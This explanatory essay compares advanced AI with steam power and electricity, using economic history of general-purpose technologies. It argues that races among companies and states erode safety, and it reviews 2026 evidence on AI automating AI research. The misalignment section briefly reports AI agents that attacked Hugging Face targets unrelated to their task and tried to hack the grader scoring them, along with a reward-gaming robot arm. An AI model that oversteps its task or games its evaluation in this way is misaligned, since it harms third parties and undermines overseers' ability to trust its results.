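# Comparing advanced AI with steam power and electricity, and how competition adds to its risks

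## The argument and its premises

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as writing a computer program or answering a legal question. Economists, executives and AI researchers often compare its likely effect on society with that of steam power, which spread with the industrial revolution, and of electricity, which followed about a century later. Several companies and at least two states, the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable AI, and some of those who make the comparison warn that this rivalry may make all the competitors less careful than such a powerful technology requires.

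Will Henshall (2023) made the argument in *The steam engine changed the world. Artificial intelligence could destroy it*, published in The Boston Globe while he was a graduate student of public policy at Harvard. He began by describing steam as a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam powered factories, trains and farm machinery, and the countries that adopted it overtook the others economically and conquered some of them. Henshall expected AI to be the next general-purpose technology. He cited a 2018 McKinsey Global Institute forecast that AI could add $13 trillion to world economic activity by 2030, and he thought the leading countries would gain a disproportionate share, along with military advantages and the power to set standards. Governments were already acting as Britain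 had when it helped to fund early steam engines and put tariffs on foreign ones. The United States spent $10.8 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2021, $9.3 billion of it through the Department of Defense, and was trying to keep advanced chips from China.

Henshall argued that the comparison fails on danger. His first fear was an accident. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided to wait for confirmation from other systems. A military that had given such decisions to AI for the sake of speed might have nobody in Petrov's place. Henshall also feared that a country might strike first if its rival seemed close to an especially powerful system, and that AI capabilities would spread through publication or theft however closely their inventors guarded them. He argued that competition makes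 accidents more likely because it can pull money and effort out of safety and into capability. Futurism's *Both countries could face catastrophe* quoted his warning that "this competition comes with huge risks." He thought it impractical to ask the rivals to stop competing, so he proposed more modest measures, such as compulsory risk assessments at home and a treaty against letting machines launch nuclear weapons.

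Three years later people inside the companies were making much the same argument. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the United States to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI research. They wanted to give safety and security measures time to catch up, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported. "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity," wrote Laura Weidinger, a staff research scientist at Google commenting in a personal capacity, then people had better be intentional about how they introduce it, and a "mindless race" without assurances on governance, safety or the public interest stands in the way. Her argument is addressed to anyone who believes AI will match electricity, though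 she did not claim that it will.

### The four premises

Henshall wrote mainly about states, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* about companies and states alike. The reasoning is the same in both cases:

1. AI will change society on the scale of steam power or electricity.
2. A technology with that reach brings large benefits and large dangers, and some of AI's dangers could be catastrophic.
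3. The companies and states that develop AI expect to lose much if they fall behind.
4. That expectation leads them to take less care than they would choose if their rivals took the same care.

The conclusion is that the risk is serious even if every one of these actors prefers safety.

Risk here means the combination of a harm's probability and severity, as defined in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. The argument needs both AI's reach and dangers, which mostly affect severity, and competition, which mostly affects probability. If studios race recklessly to release a new video game, buyers get a game that crashes, but there is little further harm. If a single cautious institution had AI to itself, with no close competitors, it might still make mistakes, but it could test each new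 system for as long as it liked.

The premise about AI's reach has weaker and stronger forms. An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) presented the weaker form, that AI may rival steam, electricity and computing, but history suggests its full economic effect will take time. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented the stronger form in *Transformative AI has arrived. It demands urgent global action* (2026), which he wrote after the developer Anthropic had judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would match or exceed that of the industrial revolution. The difference affects the rest of the argument because a slow transformation leaves more time to notice and correct mistakes.

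In this argument, AI's reach raises the stakes, and belief in its importance also strengthens the rivalry, because the more a technology promises, the more an actor stands to lose by coming late to it. For example, an executive who tells investors that AI is the new electricity also gives competitors a reason to hurry.

Part of the argument would still hold even if AI's economic effects turned out to be modest. Nuclear weapons never spread through the economy as electricity did, yet states raced to build them at great danger to everyone. If AI helped a small group make a biological weapon, the number of deaths would not depend on how much AI had raised productivity.

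The comparison with steam and electricity is much less useful for judging catastrophic danger. Both technologies changed most of economic life, but neither could have ended civilisation through a single malfunction, so Henshall had to abandon the analogy here. In *AI's advances will echo the internet, not the steam engine*, Parmy Olson complained that the steam metaphor had become a cliché and made the future look too rosy. She seems right about the danger. Evidence that AI could be catastrophic has to come from AI itself. Someone can accept such evidence and still expect great benefits, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and in the next paragraph listed loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption among its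 risks.

The fear of falling behind is easier to document. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, constrained only by money and physical limits. According to Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, many politicians and defence planners in the United States and China believe that the winner will secure global dominance. They may be wrong, but the premise concerns what competitors expect, and a government that overestimates the prize will hurry just as much as one that judges it correctly.

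Fear of falling behind does not by itself make anyone careless. If customers pay for safety, a company might respond to a rival by becoming safer, and Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to start this kind of "race to the top". The fourth premise therefore also requires that care take time or money the actor believes it cannot spare. Bengio and colleagues provide some support for the premise, finding that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management.

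The standard of care in the fourth premise is the actor's own. A company might gladly test a new system for six months if all its rivals did the same, but if it expects them to take two months, it takes two months as well. Managers at every company would prefer the longer test, but a company that adopted it alone would lose customers to the rest. This is a collective action problem, in which each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had agreed to act otherwise. It can happen even if nobody is reckless or greedy. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described the real situation in these terms in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Gao and the other signatories know the pressure at first hand, which gives their testimony weight. It should still be discounted somewhat, since blaming the competition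 is a convenient excuse for a company's own choices.

The argument leaves out an important case, that of a developer that underrates the danger. Such a developer would be careless even without rivals, and an agreement among competitors would not fix the problem. They would settle on the level of care that each already wanted, which could be too low.

### The terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output, such as an answer or a description. It contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers do not write the program's rules by hand, but use an automatic procedure that changes the weights during training to reduce the model's errors on examples. The first stage of training uses an immense collection of material from across the internet and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised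 chips. Developers then refine the model, partly by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they do not. Bengio and colleagues write that the inner workings of the resulting program "remain poorly understood".

An AI agent is a system that uses one or more models to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. It can create files, act on the web and pass tasks to other agents. It may have acted on a mistake before anyone checks its work, whereas a person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ignore it.

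Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Training by reward makes this possible, because developers can reward only what they manage to specify. Henshall gave the example of a simulated robot arm meant to stack Lego bricks. The researchers rewarded it for getting the underside of a brick high off the surface, and it learned to flip the brick over. A far more serious case came in the summer of 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Amodei, the agents went after targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

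A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. California enacted a more precise definition in September 2025, in a law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier developer as one that trains a broadly usable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one that also has annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the number of large frontier developers at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, and the law requires a state department to consider each year whether the definitions still fit.

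"Catastrophic" covers a very wide range of outcomes in this debate. Under the California law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
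- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Henshall meant much larger harms, up to nuclear war and AI systems that overpower humanity. A bad railway accident can kill more than 50 people, so by the death toll alone steam was catastrophic too. AI differs from steam in this respect only if those larger harms are possible.

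### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now write and test software, contribute to research in mathematics and the sciences, and work as agents on tasks that would take a skilled person days. They have improved quickly. At the start of 2026 Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, reported that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks of about half an hour. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work. Amodei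 wrote in the same month that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He attributed this mainly to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then help to build the next. People still guide much of the work. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

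## What steam power and electricity did to the economy

Steam and electricity each took decades to raise productivity much, and economists usually begin explaining the delay by noting that both were general-purpose technologies. In the standard definition, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, such a technology is widely used, keeps improving and leads to further invention in the industries that use it. According to Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, the improvement comes partly from the money that a growing number of users spend on the technology.

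A general-purpose technology, unlike a product that is merely common, leads to further invention. Nearly every business has a door lock, but a better lock does not lead a bakery to invent anything.

The definition depends on a link between the technology's makers and its users. When an engineering company produces a smaller and cheaper electric motor, a factory owner has more to gain from designing machines and buildings to suit it. Factories designed this way then buy more motors, so the company has more to gain from the next improvement.

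The same link leads both sides to invest too little. Suppose a better motor would cost its maker $10 million to develop, bring the maker $8 million in extra profit and save factory owners $6 million. The motor would be worth $14 million in all, but the maker would lose $2 million and so does not develop it. A factory owner who could work out a better layout has a similar problem, because some of the gain would go to motor makers and to other factories that copied the layout. In principle the two sides could negotiate a deal, but a motor maker cannot negotiate with thousands of users, many of whom do not yet know how they would use the motor. Vannuccini and Prytkova describe the result as a coordination game, which can settle into a virtuous circle or into a vicious one where each side holds back because the other does.

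In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, an inventor moves too slowly because other people collect part of the benefit. The warnings about AI describe almost the opposite problem, a race in which developers move too fast because other people bear part of the harm. AI could have both problems at once if developers rush out new models while the hospitals, schools and firms that have to adapt to them spend too little on adapting.

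### Measuring a technology's contribution

Economists use growth accounting to measure what a technology adds to growth. They divide the growth of output into a part due to more labour, a part due to more capital (such as machines and buildings) and a remainder, which is the growth of total factor productivity. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains this growth as squeezing more output out of the same inputs.

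A single technology's contribution to economic growth is roughly how fast it improves multiplied by the share of the economy that uses it. If firms use a technology to produce 2% of the economy's output, and productivity there rises by 10% a year, the technology adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth (0.02 × 10). If they used it to produce 20% of output, the same improvement would add about 2 points. A technology can therefore improve rapidly for years with little effect on national statistics if only a small part of the economy uses it.

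A technology also contributes when workers get more of the equipment that embodies it. The full sum for growth in output per worker is:

contribution = (equipment's share of national income × growth of equipment per worker) + (share of output × growth of productivity in that output)

Railway capital per worker in Britain grew by 22.8% a year between 1830 and 1850, but railway profits were only 0.6% of national income, so this investment in equipment added about 0.14 percentage points a year to economic growth.

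These figures come from Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian at the London School of Economics. Crafts (2003) points out in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that the method does not measure how much slower growth would have been without the technology. Without steam engines to buy, investors would have bought something else. His estimates also leave out spillovers, meaning gains in other industries that nobody paid the technology's makers for. The first omission overstates the technology's effect on growth and the second understates it, but nobody knows by how much.

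### Steam

Crafts's estimates of what steam added to the growth of British output per worker, in percentage points a year, are as follows:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam made its largest contribution to the economy about 80 years later, after the period usually called the industrial revolution. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) cites an estimate by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that without Watt's invention, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower.

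Steam contributed so little at first because few businesses had a reason to use it. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and for most users a water wheel was cheaper. The annual cost of a unit of steam power in a Lancashire textile mill was the same in 1830 as in 1800. British steam engines did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when steam and water each provided 160,000 horsepower. High-pressure engines made steam power cheaper, but they needed better boilers, which textile mills could not buy at a sensible price until the 1840s. Work that had taken 30 pounds of coal before Watt took 12.5 with his engine, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, and 2 with those of the early twentieth. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles accounted for almost half of all steam power, and farms and most services hardly used it.

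Crafts also used falling costs to measure the engines' productivity. In constant prices, one horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Britain used about 9.66 million horsepower in 1910, so the saving came to nearly £38 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

At its peak, steam contributed perhaps a third of the growth in British output per worker, which was, by a rough calculation from Crafts's figures, a little over 1% a year in the mid-nineteenth century. Compounded from 1830 to 1910, steam's contributions raised output per worker by about a fifth. That is a large gain for one technology, but it took eighty years and is much smaller than the phrase "steam changed the world" suggests.

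Spillovers might raise the total, though probably not for the early period. Inventors had developed the great advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had let Manchester and Birmingham grow before the railways came. Spillovers are more likely in the later nineteenth century. *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg's study of the Corliss engine, an efficient American design, points out that water power was cheap but tied factories to suitable rivers. According to Crafts, they argued that the engine's smooth and economical power helped manufacturers to gather in cities and build larger plants. If so, the true figures for steam are higher than the table's, but the gains came even later.

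The IMF magazine article *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) reports the historian Robert Allen's finding that output per worker rose in the early industrial revolution while real wages stagnated. Wages grew in line with productivity only after about 1850. Mechanised weaving ruined Manchester's hand-loom weavers, many of whom worked eighteen-hour days for collapsing pay. Kishtainy attributes the later improvement partly to new jobs that technology created, such as those of engineers and telephone operators.

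### Electricity

Electricity reached its largest effect in about half the time steam took, and the effect was sharper. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The Stanford economist Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Edison had opened the first central power stations in 1881, but by 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

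The delay came mostly from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine, so machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners built their factories several floors high to keep the shafts short, with walls strong enough to hold the shafts. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

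The next arrangement was "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. It remained popular until the 1920s, when factories began to change to "unit drive", with a separate motor on every machine. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that materials moved faster and without doubling back, and that managers could alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Most of these savings had little to do with the price of energy.

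An owner whose old factory still worked had no reason to tear it down for this layout. Electricity from power companies also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917. Architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories, one site at a time. Their staff took this knowledge with them when they moved between firms, so no firm could keep much of the profit from learning. David thought this made adoption slower than was best for society, which is an example of the underinvestment that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

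Growth in total factor productivity in American manufacturing then jumped from about 0.5% a year between 1899 and 1919 to 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over the second period, the share of factory power supplied by electric motors rose from just over half to nearly 80%. Productivity growth accelerated in thirteen of the fourteen main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. It accelerated most in the industries that had installed the most motors on individual machines, an arrangement called unit drive. Crafts reports that David and Wright, using a statistical comparison of industries, attributed 2.4 percentage points of the annual growth to unit drive, or about half of the acceleration.

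Manufacturing was roughly 30% of the American economy, so those 2.4 points amount to about 0.7 points for the whole economy. Crafts puts the rest of electricity's contribution in the 1920s at about 0.3 points. The total of around 1 point a year is more than twice what steam contributed in its best period, and most of it came from redesigned factories.

Electricity was one of several causes of this surge. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and in the decade to the early 1920s the hourly wage of industrial workers rose by 50 to 70% relative to other prices. Employers therefore had to use labour more efficiently, whatever powered their machines. Henry Ford was also showing other manufacturers how his assembly line worked. David and Wright conclude that the surge required this combination.

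In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) raise a more damaging objection. They compared the electrification of manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. If electricity raises productivity in general, it should have done so in all five countries, but they found no such general boost. Among 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, they found that those using more electricity had at best moderately better productivity.

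Lower electricity use explains some of this, since a country that uses less of a technology should gain less from it. American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones for most of the period, and British manufacturers in 1935 paid around 50% more per unit. Five years in the middle of a depression is also a short time to look for the results of rebuilding factories. But the objection shows that David's story is mainly an American one, and that anyone who expects AI to repeat it should say which country and decade they have in mind.

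### Harder cases

Once economists had the idea of a general-purpose technology, they applied it widely. One well-known list includes the waterwheel, railways, motor vehicles, lasers, the internet and even the factory system. David and Wright worried that the concept was "getting out of hand", since history may not be long enough to contain so many separate revolutions. According to Ristuccia and Solomou, the economist Alexander Field compared eleven such lists and found that only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on all of them.

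The railway improved for decades and carried almost every industry's goods. But it provided only transport, and a shipper who moved from canal to rail did not usually have to reinvent anything. It seems better to treat the railway as an invention that steam made possible, as Crafts does. Railways supplied 0.16 of the 0.20 points that steam added between 1830 and 1850, so if they were counted separately, steam's contribution would look negligible until the second half of the century.

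**The computer** has all three marks, but for years it seemed to have no effect. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, attributed this to delay. He calculated that the American economy of the late 1980s was about as computerised as its factories had been electrified at the start of the century. He also said that personal computers had let people produce better-looking documents without much changing how organisations worked. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave mismeasurement as another reason. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2019), they wrote that such technologies require "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments". A company that spends a year retraining its staff and reorganising its work records the cost but no new asset, so it looks less productive than it is.

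Crafts doubted that there was a puzzle, and concluded that the real paradox was that people had expected so much so soon. He estimated that information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, well above steam's peak of 0.38. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality, while nobody has done so for steam engines. Crafts's estimate suggests that this adjustment adds nearly 0.2 points to the technology figure, which would still be higher than steam's without it.

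**Nuclear power** fails the test, although David mentions it as the last technology before the computer to inspire such strong hopes and fears. Nuclear power stations mainly produce electricity, and a factory motor runs the same way whether the current comes from uranium or coal, so manufacturers had nothing to redesign. Reactors also power submarines and make materials for medicine, but these uses are a small part of the economy.

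### Does AI meet the test?

AI clearly meets the criterion of continued improvement, since the tasks that agents can complete became much longer during 2026. The evidence on wide use has changed since 2021, when Vannuccini and Prytkova could describe AI as a collection of programs that each did one job, such as recognising images or playing a game. They quoted a critic who called such systems "data hungry, shallow, brittle", and thought it premature to call AI a general-purpose technology. In December 2026 a single model can write software, answer legal questions and help to prove theorems, so that part of their case is out of date. AI's reach is still limited because much of the economy is physical. Kishtainy's examples of work that machines would have to take over include cutting hair and soothing crying toddlers. An industry may also be able to use AI without yet using it throughout its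 work.

Further invention is the hardest mark to judge. The most dramatic reports are of AI companies using AI to improve AI. Like a motor factory running on its own motors, this speeds up the technology but doesn't show that anybody else is inventing more. AI's contributions to mathematics and the sciences are better evidence, because there the users are making the discoveries. Kishtainy goes further and calls AI a new method of invention. The equivalent of the single-storey factory would be a hospital or law firm that had rebuilt its work around AI and become much more productive as a result. Experiments of this kind can probably be found, but nothing yet on the scale of thirteen industries out of fourteen. Kishtainy's judgement that AI is likely to be a general-purpose technology seems right, with the uncertainty mostly about whether it leads to further invention.

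Vannuccini and Prytkova also object that the concept was meant for an individual technology, whereas AI is a large technical system, more like the internet or a telephone network than a motor. This objection does not depend on how capable AI is. An AI system needs algorithms, computing power, data and a defined setting in which to act. Different companies supply these under different rules, and each part develops at its own pace. Chip manufacturing, for instance, is an old industry with a few big firms and high barriers to entry, while the market for data is young and opaque.

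AI fits the description of a large technical system better now than it did in 2021, because training a leading model depends on so many specialised chips. But AI may well be a general-purpose technology too, because a technology can be both, as electricity was. David described the dynamo as one node in a physical network, and the factories of the 1920s got their cheap power from large regional grids.

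The choice of label mainly affects what governments and companies focus on. Someone who thinks of AI as a general-purpose technology will look at its users and expect a delay while firms reorganise. They may want public money to fund training and experiments that no single firm would pay for. Someone who thinks of it as a large technical system will look for the part that holds back the rest and ask who owns it. Vannuccini and Prytkova warn that treating AI separately from the rest of the system could lead to misplaced investment, and they see high set-up costs and concentrated market power among its producers.

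The system view is the more useful of the two for the argument about competition. If a frontier developer needs an enormous supply of chips that only a few firms can make, the number of serious competitors will stay small, and a government can try to slow one of them down by restricting its access to chips. The United States is already doing this by trying to keep advanced chips from China.

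## How large and how fast AI's effects could be

People who say that AI will be as big as electricity usually mean that it will change a great deal, that it will do so quickly, and that nobody will be able to undo the change. Any of these claims can be true without the others. Electricity changed a great deal, but American factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit. For much of that time, an owner could have gone back to steam. This became hard only after manufacturers had put up buildings that had no room for the overhead shafts steam power needed. Smaller changes can also be hard to undo. Leaded petrol changed the way people lived much less than electricity did, but some of the lead is still in the soil.

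The argument about competition depends heavily on the third claim. Even a slow transformation is dangerous if some early mistakes are permanent. A company that rushes out a faulty product can usually withdraw it and lose mainly money, but it cannot withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, because anyone may have kept a copy.

### Grades of transformation

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This meaning comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, then the head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The definition depends on effects, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky also suggested more concrete tests. AI would count if it could do either everything human scientists do in developing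 a technology that drives such a transition, or most of the world's full-time jobs of 2016 at roughly the cost of human labour.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone distinguished three levels of practically irreversible change from AI. Narrowly transformative AI would change one area of life, such as warfare. Transformative AI would change most important parts of life and society, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for this highest level.

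AI could equal electricity and still fall well short of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. Electricity added around one percentage point a year to American growth for about a decade. The industrial revolution started growth that has continued ever since, in economies where living standards had barely risen for centuries. Laura Weidinger supposed that AI would be "as transformational as electricity", which requires only the middle grade of impact.

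Comparisons with steam are harder to interpret because steam engines alone raised British output per worker by only about a fifth in eighty years, while people who compare AI with steam usually have the whole industrial revolution in mind. By that measure, steam's effect would be easier for AI to match than electricity's, and far easier than that of the industrial revolution.

### A new method of invention

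If steam added so little before 1830, the industrial revolution must have been so important for some other reason. Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that its essence was the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than fast productivity growth at the time, and that this new method sped up technological progress in the long run.

A single invention, however good, raises output once and stops adding to growth when everyone has it, whereas a better way of inventing raises the growth rate itself. Suppose productivity grows by 0.5% a year in one country and by 1.5% in another. If the two start level, output per worker after a century will be about 2.7 times as high in the second country as in the first. Crafts thinks AI may be the basis for a fourth industrial revolution because it could raise the productivity of research and development.

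The best argument that the comparison with electricity understates AI is that AI systems can do parts of the research themselves. Electric light let scientists work later in the evening, but people still had to design better motors. AI systems can propose designs, write the code to test them and read the results. They can do this for AI as well as for medicine or materials, which is why people worry about recursive self-improvement.

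Crafts is also more reassuring than most about how workers fared in this period. He denies that the first industrial revolution is a precedent for a general-purpose technology seriously harming living standards. His earlier estimates fit this view, since steam's contribution was then too small to have been the main reason wages stagnated. Some workers, such as hand-loom weavers, still suffered.

The parts of research that AI does not speed up limit how much it can speed up the whole. Suppose a 100-day research project consists of 50 days of writing code and 50 days of choosing what to try, waiting for chips and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could not bring the project below 50 days. For recursive self-improvement to keep accelerating, AI has to take over the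 other parts too, or at least speed up the work on each generation of AI by more than that work gets harder.

### What the AI companies have measured

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* reports that in mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. It also reports about three agent workdays for every human one, but this ratio counts the hours agents spent running, so it measures effort rather than results. Agents were good at fixing broken research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding office hours for colleagues who needed such help. The agents did very little high-level planning.

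In November OpenAI published a second post under the same title, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The median researcher was now using $2,400 of AI a day, and the heaviest users up to $23,000, as reported by Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The post also estimated how often agents finished a task with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

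| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over, so they do not mean AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. Researchers may hand over the tasks they expect agents to do well, which would make the agents look more capable than they are. They may also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the rates would understate the agents' progress. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task in its September figures had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

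Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found some parts of the work becoming automated. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

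Then in late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Some of the conflict with Google's October report is about wording, since the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and the report had described roughly that sort of help. But the article also credits it with a faster launch schedule, which is harder to reconcile with the report's finding of no acceleration. The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements. Each statement may also have suited its occasion, since a safety report that finds no acceleration probably lets a company take fewer precautions, and an interview is a chance to impress customers.

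OpenAI and Google disagree less than this suggests. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck, and it noted that its computing power had also grown. Both companies found that agents were doing more of the work while people still directed it. OpenAI's belief that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" rests partly on staff impressions. Google has an index, but a steady index does not prove that AI contributed nothing, since progress might have slowed without AI.

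Counts of code are even weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but this does not mean that its models improve eight times as fast. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had already complained in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the available data, mainly benchmark scores, might not reflect real automation. They also asked whether automation speeds up capability more than safety, and whether people can still oversee research that moves faster. The figures from OpenAI and Google answer neither question.

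A more direct test is to ask AI to do research from start to finish. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes an experiment in which leading agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Kapoor and his colleagues see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer, on which AI has improved very fast, and open-ended tasks, where somebody has to judge whether the work was worth doing. If they are right, AI will keep speeding up the coding half of the hypothetical project above and do much less for the other half. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is sensible because a negative result about AI in 2026 soon goes out of date.

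### The case for decades

Two of those researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had earlier made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that AI's economic and social effects would take decades, and that people could stay in control of it as they have of other tools. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the title does not mean that AI is unimportant.

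They argue that AI's effects will take decades, and they distinguish between methods, applications and adoption. Suppose researchers train a model that reads medical scans better than any earlier one, which is an advance in methods. Turning that model into a product that works with a hospital's records is an application. For adoption, the hospital has to decide to buy the product, retrain its radiologists and settle who is responsible when it misses a tumour. Diffusion across thousands of hospitals takes even longer. Methods can improve every few months, but the later steps are slower because they depend on committees, budgets and courts.

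Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that people overrated how fast AI was spreading. A study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults three years after their first mass-market release, but computers were expensive, and their owners may have used them for many more hours than people used AI.

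The distinction between methods and adoption seems right for hospitals, and it explains why a company can have a very capable model while most of its customers work much as before. It is weakest inside AI companies. OpenAI makes the model, builds the tool and employs the people who use it, so adoption there doesn't have to wait for a sale or a regulator. The median researcher's daily use at OpenAI rose about fourfold between August and the November report. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply much less to recursive self-improvement than to the rest of the economy. The remaining limits on it are mostly computing power and the difficulty of the research.

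In *The missing quadrant*, Kapoor and Narayanan, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, keep their main idea but change the emphasis. They call AI "a transformative general-purpose technology", apparently in the sense that electricity was one, and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI has its effects. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off. In the newer one, they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to run experiments on it, though they do not expect it to overcome every obstacle.

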